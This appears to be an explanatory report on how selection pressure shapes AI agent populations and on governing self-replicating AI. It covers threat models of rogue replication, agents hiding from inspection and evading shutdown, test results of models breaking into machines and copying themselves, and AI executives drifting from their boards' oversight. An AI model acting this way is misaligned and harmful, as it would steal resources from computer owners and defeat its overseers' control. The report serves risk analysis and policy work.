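A variant gains share whenever it grows faster than average. Suppose careful AI agents grow by 10% a week, and a reckless variant that makes up 1% of the population grows by 12%. Each week, the ratio of reckless to careful agents rises by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.8%. It starts at 1 to 99, so the reckless agents reach half the population after

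ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 255 weeks.

If they grew by 20% a week, it would take about 53 weeks.

| Week | Reckless share, growing 12% | Reckless share, growing 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 2% | 44% |
| 100 | 6% | 98% |
| 200 | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 93% | over 99.9% |

With the smaller advantage, the change would be easy to overlook for the first two years. The number of careful agents also keeps growing throughout, and only their share falls. But if there were only enough computing power for 10,000 agents, the number of careful agents would fall from 9,900 to 5,000 after 255 weeks and to 100 after 510.

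The population's average growth rate rises from 10% towards 12%. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) cites a classic theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that average fitness always increases if there is no mutation. Fitness here means only the rate of spreading, so an increase isn't necessarily an improvement. The theorem also assumes that each variant's growth doesn't depend on what the others do.

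Suppose instead that simple programs meet in random pairs and play Bill and Rose's cap exchange, and that each type's weekly growth rate, in per cent, equals its average payoff. If a share *x* of the programs give, a giver averages 2*x* and a keeper averages 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*. Keepers grow faster by one percentage point whatever the mix, so they take over. Average growth is 1 + *x* per cent, so it falls from almost 2% when nearly all programs give to 1% when almost none do. The population ends up where Bill and Rose did, although no program made a decision.

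### Alexander and Critch

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, made this kind of failure famous with a story about rats on an island. The first rats have plenty to eat and spend their time making art. Once there are ten thousand of them, food runs short and some of each generation die. A sect of rats gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Fewer of its members die, and eventually there are no artists left and the rats are as hungry as before.

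In Alexander's general version, competitors have an opportunity to compete better by sacrificing another value. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, he writes of this opportunity, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." He also names things that can stop the process, including spare resources, physical limits on what anyone can sacrifice, and coordination.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. But selection depends on how much the other 5% slows growth, not on people's motives. If being nice reduced weekly growth from 10.1% to 10%, a selfish variant that started at 1% of the population would take about 97 years to reach half. That leaves a lot of time to agree on a tax or rule that cancels the variant's advantage.

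In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how something similar might happen to companies run by AI. In one of his stories, fully automated companies negotiate and build faster than others, and come to trade mainly with each other in a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. At first, each automated chief executive meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. The boards do make choices, but if one refused to cut its meetings, its company would lose ground to the rest.

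Other researchers replied that systems aligned with their owners would not cause this. Paul Christiano argued that an aligned company would automate as fully and trade as efficiently as its competitors, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders. An aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell the board. If it kept quiet, it would be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the remedy would be better alignment. Carl Shulman added that a few governments have the power to restrain companies. If honest AI advisers warned those governments that everyone, including their own leaders, was about to die, they would have strong reason to use that power.

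The replicator equation helps show how strong this objection is. A company that plans to spend its wealth on people can reinvest everything now and spend it later. While it reinvests, it grows as fast as a company that cares only about growth, so selection favors neither. Selection works only against kinds of care that slow growth immediately.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. The chief executive in his story obeys its board's instruction to move faster, and might even warn that faster decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. If small losses compound and nobody corrects them, a system that preserves 99.99% of what its owners value at each step preserves only about 37% after 10,000 steps. Critch agreed that supporting people would be a small burden in the long run, but expected entities that ignored human values to gain an advantage early on.

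The board meetings are the best part of Critch's case, because a company can delay paying its shareholders but has to check a decision while making it. Christiano answered that a system that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking is a central example of misalignment. So the dispute is partly about how much checking a good system would still need. Critch's personal estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 10% or more through such a race to the bottom and about 3% through a takeover by a single AI. He said both figures had fallen over the previous three years.

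### Breeding or going wild

Hendrycks applies selection to the traits of AI agents. He imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. An agent that only appears useful can also spread if buyers can't tell the difference. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He thinks making only some AIs safe is not enough, because less scrupulous ones would outcompete them.

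The speed of the process depends on the number of generations. If each weekly step in the earlier example were instead a one-minute generation of software, the reckless variant would reach half the population in a little over four hours.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that AI development looks more like domestication. Dogs evolved too, but breeders decided which ones reproduced, and a dog that attacked people usually left no offspring. HumanProgress explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be gravely dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision.

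Domestication doesn't fully answer Hendrycks, though. Breeders get the traits they select for, and some have bred dogs for aggression. The agent that avoids getting caught spreads because companies choose it, so it could take over a market even if people control every act of copying.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (*Quillette*, 2026) argues that ecosystem scenarios are further off than the paper suggests. Boudry points out that computer viruses and worms have spread and constantly changed since the 1980s without taking over the internet. That is useful evidence about how well defenders can keep up, but a virus can't plan its way around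 an obstacle as an AI agent might.

HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, reports that Müller and his colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Their reason, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, is that any imperfect control will select for traits that help AI systems escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

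Suppose there are a million unauthorized agents, and one in a thousand is better at hiding. All of them multiply sixfold between inspections, and each inspection removes 90% of the ordinary agents but only 80% of the hiders (the figures are this report's own). Ordinary agents then fall by 40% a round while hiders grow by 20%. After ten rounds the total has fallen to about 12,000, but half of those are hiders and the population will soon start growing again. If the agents only quadrupled between inspections, both types would die out. Imperfect control can therefore work, provided it removes even the best hiders faster than they multiply.

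### When copies stop being copies

A computer can copy a file exactly and check the result, and a population of perfect copies has no variation for selection to act on. But agents that keep notes soon start to differ. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, discusses agents like those built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that sends prompts to a language model. These agents differ from one another only in about 50 kilobytes of text, whereas a large model can fill a terabyte, 20 million times as much. To reproduce, an agent has to copy its text files to a server and start the program there. Over time, it will probably also need money for the server and the model.

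Each agent can edit its own files, and even one added line counts as a mutation. If such agents began to spread without human control, those better at raising money or avoiding shutdown, or more inclined to copy themselves, would leave more copies. The post compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and describes a catastrophe as unlikely. The underlying model also limits how capable the agents can become, however long selection continues.

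Unlike most organisms, AI agents can pass on what they have learned and improve their successors on purpose. This could speed up evolution, but it could also slow the drift in goals, because an agent that wants its goal achieved has a reason to check that each copy shares it and to delete any that don't.

Such checks have to be extremely good. If one agent in a thousand has an altered goal that makes its variant grow by 12% a week while the others grow by 10%, the variant reaches half the population in about 383 weeks. If the altered agent is one in a million, it takes about 767 weeks. Making the error a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, whereas preventing it would stop the process.

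Scarce computing power makes selection harsher, since one agent's gain is another's loss. But *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which AI systems receive computing power. As long as they do, agents will spread mainly because people want to run them.

Exact copies may not compete at all. If their shared goal is to prove a theorem, none furthers it by taking computing power from a copy that could use it better. Most of the agents that cooperated in the July attack on Hugging Face were copies of one model. However, identical instructions don't always produce a common goal. Two agents each instructed to "keep yourself running" have conflicting goals when only one server is left.

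Selection can also favour cooperation if copies mostly deal with each other. In the cap exchange, suppose a program meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random program. A giver then averages 2*r* + 2*x*(1 − *r*), and a keeper averages *r* + (1 + 2*x*)(1 − *r*). Givers grow faster if *r* is above one half. Biologists use the same reasoning, known as Hamilton's rule, to explain why animals help their relatives. As lineages diverge, programs have more trouble telling which others still give. A program that looks like a giver but keeps its cap then does best, and cooperation can break down.

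### A population threshold

The replicator equation describes the mix of a population, but not whether the population as a whole will survive. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models the survival of a population of misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents.

A population of *N* agents makes one joint attempt at a time. With probability *p*(*N*) it succeeds, and each agent then adds an average of *κ* new ones. Meanwhile a fraction *μ* of the agents disappears, because they run out of money or somebody shuts them down. The expected change during one attempt is

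*N*(*κp*(*N*) − *μ*),

so the population grows if *p*(*N*) is above *μ*/*κ*.

If the agents worked separately, each one's chance of success would be the same in a small population as in a large one, and only their individual ability would matter. When they work together, Crawley and Tanaka assume that

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*),

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a test group of *N*₀ agents and *β* measures how much extra agents help. The population then grows only if it starts above

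*N*₀((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*))^(1/*β*).

In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10% of the time, *μ*/*κ* is 20%, and *β* is 0.035, which puts the threshold at about 463 agents. If *κ* is 0.5 and *μ* is 0.1 (this report's values), populations of different sizes would change as follows.

| Agents | Chance of success | Expected change per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 10% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 16% | −2.2% |
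| 463 | 20% | 0 |
| 1,200 | 23% | +1.3% |
| 10,000 | 28% | +4.1% |

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The effect resembles a stag hunt, because joint effort benefits those who take part only if enough others do too. A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would see them die out, and might wrongly conclude that 10,000 would too. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16.

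The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. Changing one at a time in their formula gives these results.

| Change | Threshold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 463 |
| *β* is 0.025 | about 1,800 |
| *β* is 0.069 | about 90 |
| The test group succeeds 15% of the time | about 90 |
| *μ*/*κ* is 30% | about 21,000 |

The two values of *β* are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka obtained by fitting their curve to OpenAI's results on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and the test didn't involve setting up new agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the fits as a consistency check and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold.

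They also have no data on several other assumptions, such as that larger populations are no easier to detect and that computers to break into never run short. In one variant of the model, coordination becomes so difficult in large groups that the population grows only if it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

The result may depend most on the assumption that larger populations gain more computing power from each successful attempt. If one stolen account could run only 20 agents, each success would add 20 agents whatever the population's size. With the other figures unchanged, any population would then move towards about 22 agents, with no threshold or explosion. A break-in that gives access to a whole cloud provider would fit Crawley and Tanaka's assumption better.

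The model keeps the mix of agents fixed, which rules out selection within the population. An agent that skipped the joint attempt but still used the computing power the attempt won could save resources and copy itself faster. If fewer than 463 agents in a population of 1,200 were still contributing, the chance of success would fall below 20% and the whole population would start to shrink. This coordination failure would benefit the people whose computers the agents were taking over.

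## Governing AI systems that can copy themselves

Whether people can remove AI agents faster than the agents multiply depends on how well the agents copy themselves and on whether the many companies and governments that control computers act together.

### The rogue replication threat model

In November 2024, METR described a threat it called "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as autonomous agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown. The threat develops in roughly four steps.

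1. An agent escapes the control of its developer or user, or somebody releases it deliberately.
2. It earns, steals or otherwise obtains money and computing power.
3. It uses them to set up working copies, which go on to make copies of their own.
4. The copies evade shutdown well enough that new ones appear faster than people remove old ones.

Most tests measure only whether an agent can do all this. To copy itself, an agent must also try, either because somebody told it to or because copies would help it pursue another goal.

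### What the tests show

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separately tests the skills an AI system needs to copy itself. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the computers. The best of the first seven models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups with the hardest versions of the tasks. This standard isn't very demanding, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

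According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw these gains only in controlled, simplified environments, and it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. Good scores on separate tasks don't guarantee success at the whole sequence. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

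Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026 by telling each model to break into another computer, copy a model onto it and start that model running. Their published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused, so the last column below counts refusals as failures.

| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
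| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

In a separate run, the smaller Qwen model spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received a single instruction and no further human help.

That run shows that a chain of copies is possible, but not that the number of copies would grow. When copies of the larger Qwen model attacked new targets, they succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third. At a 9% success rate, a copy needs about 11 attempts on average to produce one new copy, and it has to make those attempts before somebody shuts it down.

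The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which their makers keep private, so they installed Qwen's instead. The copy would be only as capable as Qwen, so Claude's 81% success rate would not apply to the next round of copying.

Real targets would usually be harder. Air and colleagues gave the models the target's address, and each target had one simple weakness, no active defences, and the powerful chips needed to run a model, which few computers on the public internet have. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts considered the result less dramatic than it sounds. But Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task, and doing so might raise the success rates.

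Researchers in Shanghai have tested models that already had access to the machines involved. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), an open model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of attempts. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models that had to keep a service running under threat of termination. Two made copies in 80% and 100% of runs but never escaped, because they kept adding copies inside the deployment that was about to end. A high copying rate therefore doesn't show that a model can survive a shutdown. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since included replication under threat of termination in its wider risk assessments (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*).

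In October 2026, Anthropic published tests of AI self-replication on cheap internet-connected devices. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models with under 30 billion parameters could do the individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the full sequence. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic predicts that small models will match this performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

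Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that Anthropic expects early replicators to take roughly a day to double in number, though nobody has measured growth outside a laboratory. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres.

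### Copying a model or only its instructions

An agent can copy its model's weights, as the Qwen models did. It can also copy only its program and instructions and rent access to a model that runs elsewhere, as the OpenClaw agents described earlier did. METR's 2023 framework allowed for the second method. Pan and colleagues explain that the framework did not require an agent to steal its own weights, and that one of its tasks was to write an agent that used OpenAI's models over the internet.

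| | Copying the weights | Copying instructions onto a rented model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data to copy | About 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model | About 50 kilobytes for an OpenClaw agent |
| What each copy needs | A computer powerful enough to run the model | An account with a model provider, and money to pay for it |
| Who can stop it | Whoever controls each computer | The model provider, by closing the account |

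The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy their weights. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could ultimately have stopped the agents by cutting the power.

A model provider can also see the requests that copies send, so it may notice hundreds of accounts behaving alike. But this control weakens if agents can switch providers, particularly because anyone with enough chips can rent out an open-weight model (one whose weights are public). A closed model can also install an open-weight one, as Claude did with Qwen.

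Closing an account also doesn't erase what copies have learned if their notes survive elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, a 9-billion-parameter model read notes left by earlier copies, and its success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

### Shutdown as a collective-action problem

Once copies run on many people's computers, nobody can switch them all off alone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) showed that problems of this kind differ according to how individual efforts combine. If the members of a group contribute *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, the amount of a public good that everyone receives may be

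- the sum of the contributions, as with the common pot;
- the smallest contribution, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), which makes it a weakest-link good; or
- the largest contribution, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), which makes it a best-shot good.

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link good is flood protection on a low-lying island where each resident builds the dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are. The minimum-effort experiments described earlier have the same structure. Defence against a single missile is a best-shot good, because one accurate shot protects everyone.

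Stopping a population of copies involves all three.

| Task | How efforts combine | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting copies | Mostly best-shot | One good method of recognizing them can serve everyone, if its inventor shares it |
| Removing copies | Sum, or weakest-link | It depends on whether copies can gather where nobody removes them |
| Refusing hosting and payment | Weakest-link | Copies need only one willing provider with enough capacity |
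| Cleaning up | Best-shot for writing a repair, sum for installing it | One team can write the repair, but each owner has to install it |

A best-shot task fails if everyone waits for somebody else to do it, so a government can often solve this by paying one capable team. A weakest-link task requires a way to bring the least willing participants up to a minimum standard.

Copies are still difficult to detect, even though one successful detection can help everybody. Air and colleagues expect large file transfers and unusual chip use to reveal copies, but ordinary AI work produces the same signs. Their models took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. A machine that made one copy an hour would make 240 in that time, even if none of the copies replicated.

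The Australian government commissioned the Gradient Institute, a research organization, to study such problems. In the resulting report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that nobody on the open internet can watch the whole population of agents. They also find that organizations tend not to share what they learn from incidents. If an organization keeps a best-shot good such as one of these lessons secret, only that organization benefits.

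### When a few hosts refuse to act

Suppose there are 10,000 copies. Each week they produce new copies equal to 30% of their number at the start of the week, while cooperating hosts remove 50% of the copies they had at the start of the week. The other hosts remove none. (These figures are an illustration, not an estimate.)

If the copies spread evenly over all hosts every week, and a fraction *h* of hosts refuse to act, the weekly change is

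0.3 − 0.5(1 − *h*) = 0.5*h* − 0.2.

The population shrinks only if this is below zero, which requires *h* to be below 40%. (If hosts also removed half of each week's new copies, the limit would be about 54%.) Removal then depends on total effort, and a few refusals have little effect.

But copies have no reason to spread evenly if they do better on some hosts than on others. If copies on refusing hosts can stay there and place their new copies there too, their number grows by 30% a week whatever the other hosts do.

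| Hosts that refuse | Copies after 20 weeks, spread evenly | Copies after 20 weeks, if they can stay with refusing hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 115 | 115 |
| 1% | 131 | 19,100 |
| 20% | 1,220 | 380,000 |
| 40% | 10,000 | 760,000 |

If 1% of hosts refuse, only 100 copies start on those safe hosts, but their descendants soon outnumber the original population. The problem is worse if some copies are better than others at finding such hosts, because imperfect removal then selects for those copies, as described earlier.

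The last column assumes that refusing hosts never run out of room. If they can hold only 500 copies instead, they will eventually fill up and send 150 new copies a week to cooperating hosts, where the number would otherwise fall by 20% a week. The number on cooperating hosts settles at 750, because 20% of 750 is 150. The total then stays at 1,250, and the cooperating hosts have to keep removing copies indefinitely. A provider that refuses to help is therefore much less dangerous if it has little capacity.

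Speed also matters because the faster copies multiply, the larger the share hosts must remove to keep the number steady. A population growing 30% a week doubles in about 18 days. If copies doubled every day, as Anthropic predicts for early replicators, hosts would have to remove half of all copies daily.

### Who gains from leaving copies running

A cloud provider may earn money from copies that pay their bills. Air and colleagues put the rent for a chip that can run the smaller Qwen model at $1 to $2 an hour. If copies rented 1,000 such chips at $1.50 an hour, the provider would take in about $1.1 million a month. If it removed the copies, it would lose that income, use staff time and risk cutting off honest customers, while most of the benefit would go to potential victims elsewhere. A model provider faces the same choice about closing the copies' accounts.

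The owner of a hacked TV box gains nothing from the AI copies running on it, but may never notice them. Replacing the box costs the owner money and mainly protects strangers. The manufacturer has already been paid and may see little profit in fixing old products. Others benefit directly, such as customers who buy cheap work from the agents, criminals who share the proceeds, or a government whose rivals the agents attack.

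These parties need different remedies. A host that would join a general clean-up if others did, but doubts that they will, is in a stag hunt, and an assurance contract could help. Such a contract doesn't work for a host that profits from the copies, because it would rather keep them even if everyone else cooperated. Other hosts or governments would have to pay it, penalize it or stop dealing with it.

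### Duties on computing and model providers

Governments could require providers to identify their large customers, look for unauthorized copies and act quickly on warnings. A legal minimum suits a weakest-link task because it raises the lowest contribution. It also protects careful providers from losing business to careless ones.

Hyperdimensional argues that nobody should be able to rent large-scale computing power anonymously. In the first RepliBench tests, every model failed a simulated identity check, but AISI expected later models to do much better because image generation was improving. An agent might also persuade or pay a person to open an account for it.

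Such duties would not reach hacked devices in people's homes, where security standards for manufacturers would help more. They also would not bind providers in countries that didn't adopt them. But an agreement among the countries with most of the world's chips would greatly reduce the computing power available to copies.

Providers willing to order a halt also need legal protection. Reid and colleagues point out that a halt across several platforms would interrupt legitimate business, and that an operator's legal cover for ordering one is unclear. Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers that stop trading in a crisis, but no standards body has brought AI platforms together to build an equivalent.

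### Registering agents and their copies

Hyperdimensional proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, much like a US Social Security number. The identifier would link most agents to a responsible person. An agent with no owner could also have one, and if it committed crimes, it would lose access to the legitimate economy and have its assets frozen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) proposes a registry that ties each AI system to one or more identified people or companies. The paper's definition of an agent includes any copy that an agent makes of itself.

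A rogue agent won't register voluntarily, so registration works mainly by letting banks, shops and providers turn away unregistered agents, which reduces those agents' income. Suppose this halved the copies' growth in the worked example to 15% a week. If the copies were evenly spread, their number would then fall as long as fewer than 70% of hosts refused to act, instead of 40%. Copies on refusing hosts would still multiply, but would double in about five weeks instead of less than three.

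The registry has to track which copies belong together. If each copy could obtain a new identity, blacklisting one would achieve little. Hyperdimensional considers tying identifiers to a model or model family, so that misconduct by some copies could lead to a ban on all ownerless agents using that model. This would make it harder to escape punishment by copying, but would also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

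The infrastructure for this doesn't exist. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards are mature, but no widely trusted body issues identities to agents. People who run agents on their own machines have no natural issuer, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone at once that an identity is no longer valid. Counting agents is already hard. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

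### Liability for the original deployer

Whoever first deploys an agent can usually do the most to prevent its escape, so they are the natural party to hold liable. Under strict liability, they would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether to impose strict liability, and warn that it could discourage people from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

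Courts would also need evidence of where a copy came from. If investigators traced only one escape in five, a deployer who faced $50 million in damages would pay an average of $10 million per escape. Liability might even encourage a deployer to conceal an escape during the hours when others could most easily stop it. A law could counter this by reducing the damages for deployers who report escapes immediately.

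Liability has little effect after a population of agents has spread, because the deployer can no longer recall it. It may also be impossible to collect damages from someone who released an agent anonymously. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The case will test developers' duties before an escape, when precautions can still work. The state claims that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

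### Caps on copies and spending

Reid and colleagues suggest that organizations deploying an agent limit how many copies it can make, how much computing power it can use and how much it can spend in total. They offer these limits as precautions, not as a proposed law. They also suggest using models that lack the ability to replicate, but leave AI developers and safety researchers to set the threshold for that ability.

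Suppose a company allows an agent to run at most 50 copies and spend at most $500 a day. If each copy needs its own chip at $1.50 an hour, the budget pays for only about 14 copies running all day, so the spending cap takes effect first. If the agent finds a model cheap enough that $500 pays for more than 50 copies, the limit on copies takes effect instead.

Caps work only while the deployer controls the agent's accounts. An agent that earns or steals its own money can ignore a spending limit, and the deployer can't count copies on other people's machines. Caps are therefore useful against runaway copying inside a company and as an early warning, but they can't contain a population that has already escaped.

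### Limits on open weights

Every Qwen model that copied itself in the May 2026 study was publicly available. Air and colleagues point out that people can remove an open model's safety training, and that the Qwen models refused inconsistently even with that training in place. Governments could require developers to test models for replication ability before publishing their weights, and to withhold the weights of models that perform too well.

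Such a rule can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It is also a weakest-link measure, because one developer in one country can supply weights to the whole world. But keeping stronger models private could still slow the growth of escaped agents' abilities and give computer owners time to secure their machines. Much of the burden would fall on researchers and small companies, many of whom rely on open models.

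Hyperdimensional opposes a ban on open weights because it would not prevent escapes and people may need open models to defend themselves. A defender with a good open model can search for weaknesses without depending on a large company. The argument is strongest if defenders can repair weaknesses as fast as attackers find them, which seems less likely for home devices that nobody maintains.

Developers of closed models have relaxed some of their rules on self-replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once listed self-replication among the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. A rule that applied only to open models would therefore leave a gap, especially if somebody stole a closed model's weights.

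### If escape is inevitable

Hyperdimensional argues for resilience on the grounds that some AI systems will escape human control whatever governments do. It argues that alignment can't prevent this because nobody can impose good alignment on every developer. Some people have also told its author that they intend to release uncontrolled agents deliberately. It predicts that a full ban on ownerless agents would push them all into crime, and favors letting law-abiding ones work to support themselves.

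Computing costs are the main natural limit on these agents, because a copy that can't buy or steal computing power stops running. Resilience would tighten that limit, since better-secured devices leave copies fewer places to run and better fraud prevention reduces their income. It would also affect copies on hosts that refuse to remove them, if those copies need money or new machines. Another advantage over voluntary removal is that people who secure their own systems get much of the benefit themselves.

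The proposal to let ownerless agents work is less convincing. Hyperdimensional itself predicts that competition would reduce their legal wages to subsistence, while crime would sometimes pay much better. Losing access to badly paid work may not deter an agent that can earn more by stealing. Agents could also spend their legal income on more copies of themselves, so a government that allowed them to work would probably still need to limit their numbers.

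One reader objected that calling escape inevitable excuses the companies that build these systems. Even if some escapes are certain, prevention can delay them, make them rarer, and limit how capable the escaped agents are. Security updates and identity systems take years to build, so each year without a serious escape gives people more time to build them.
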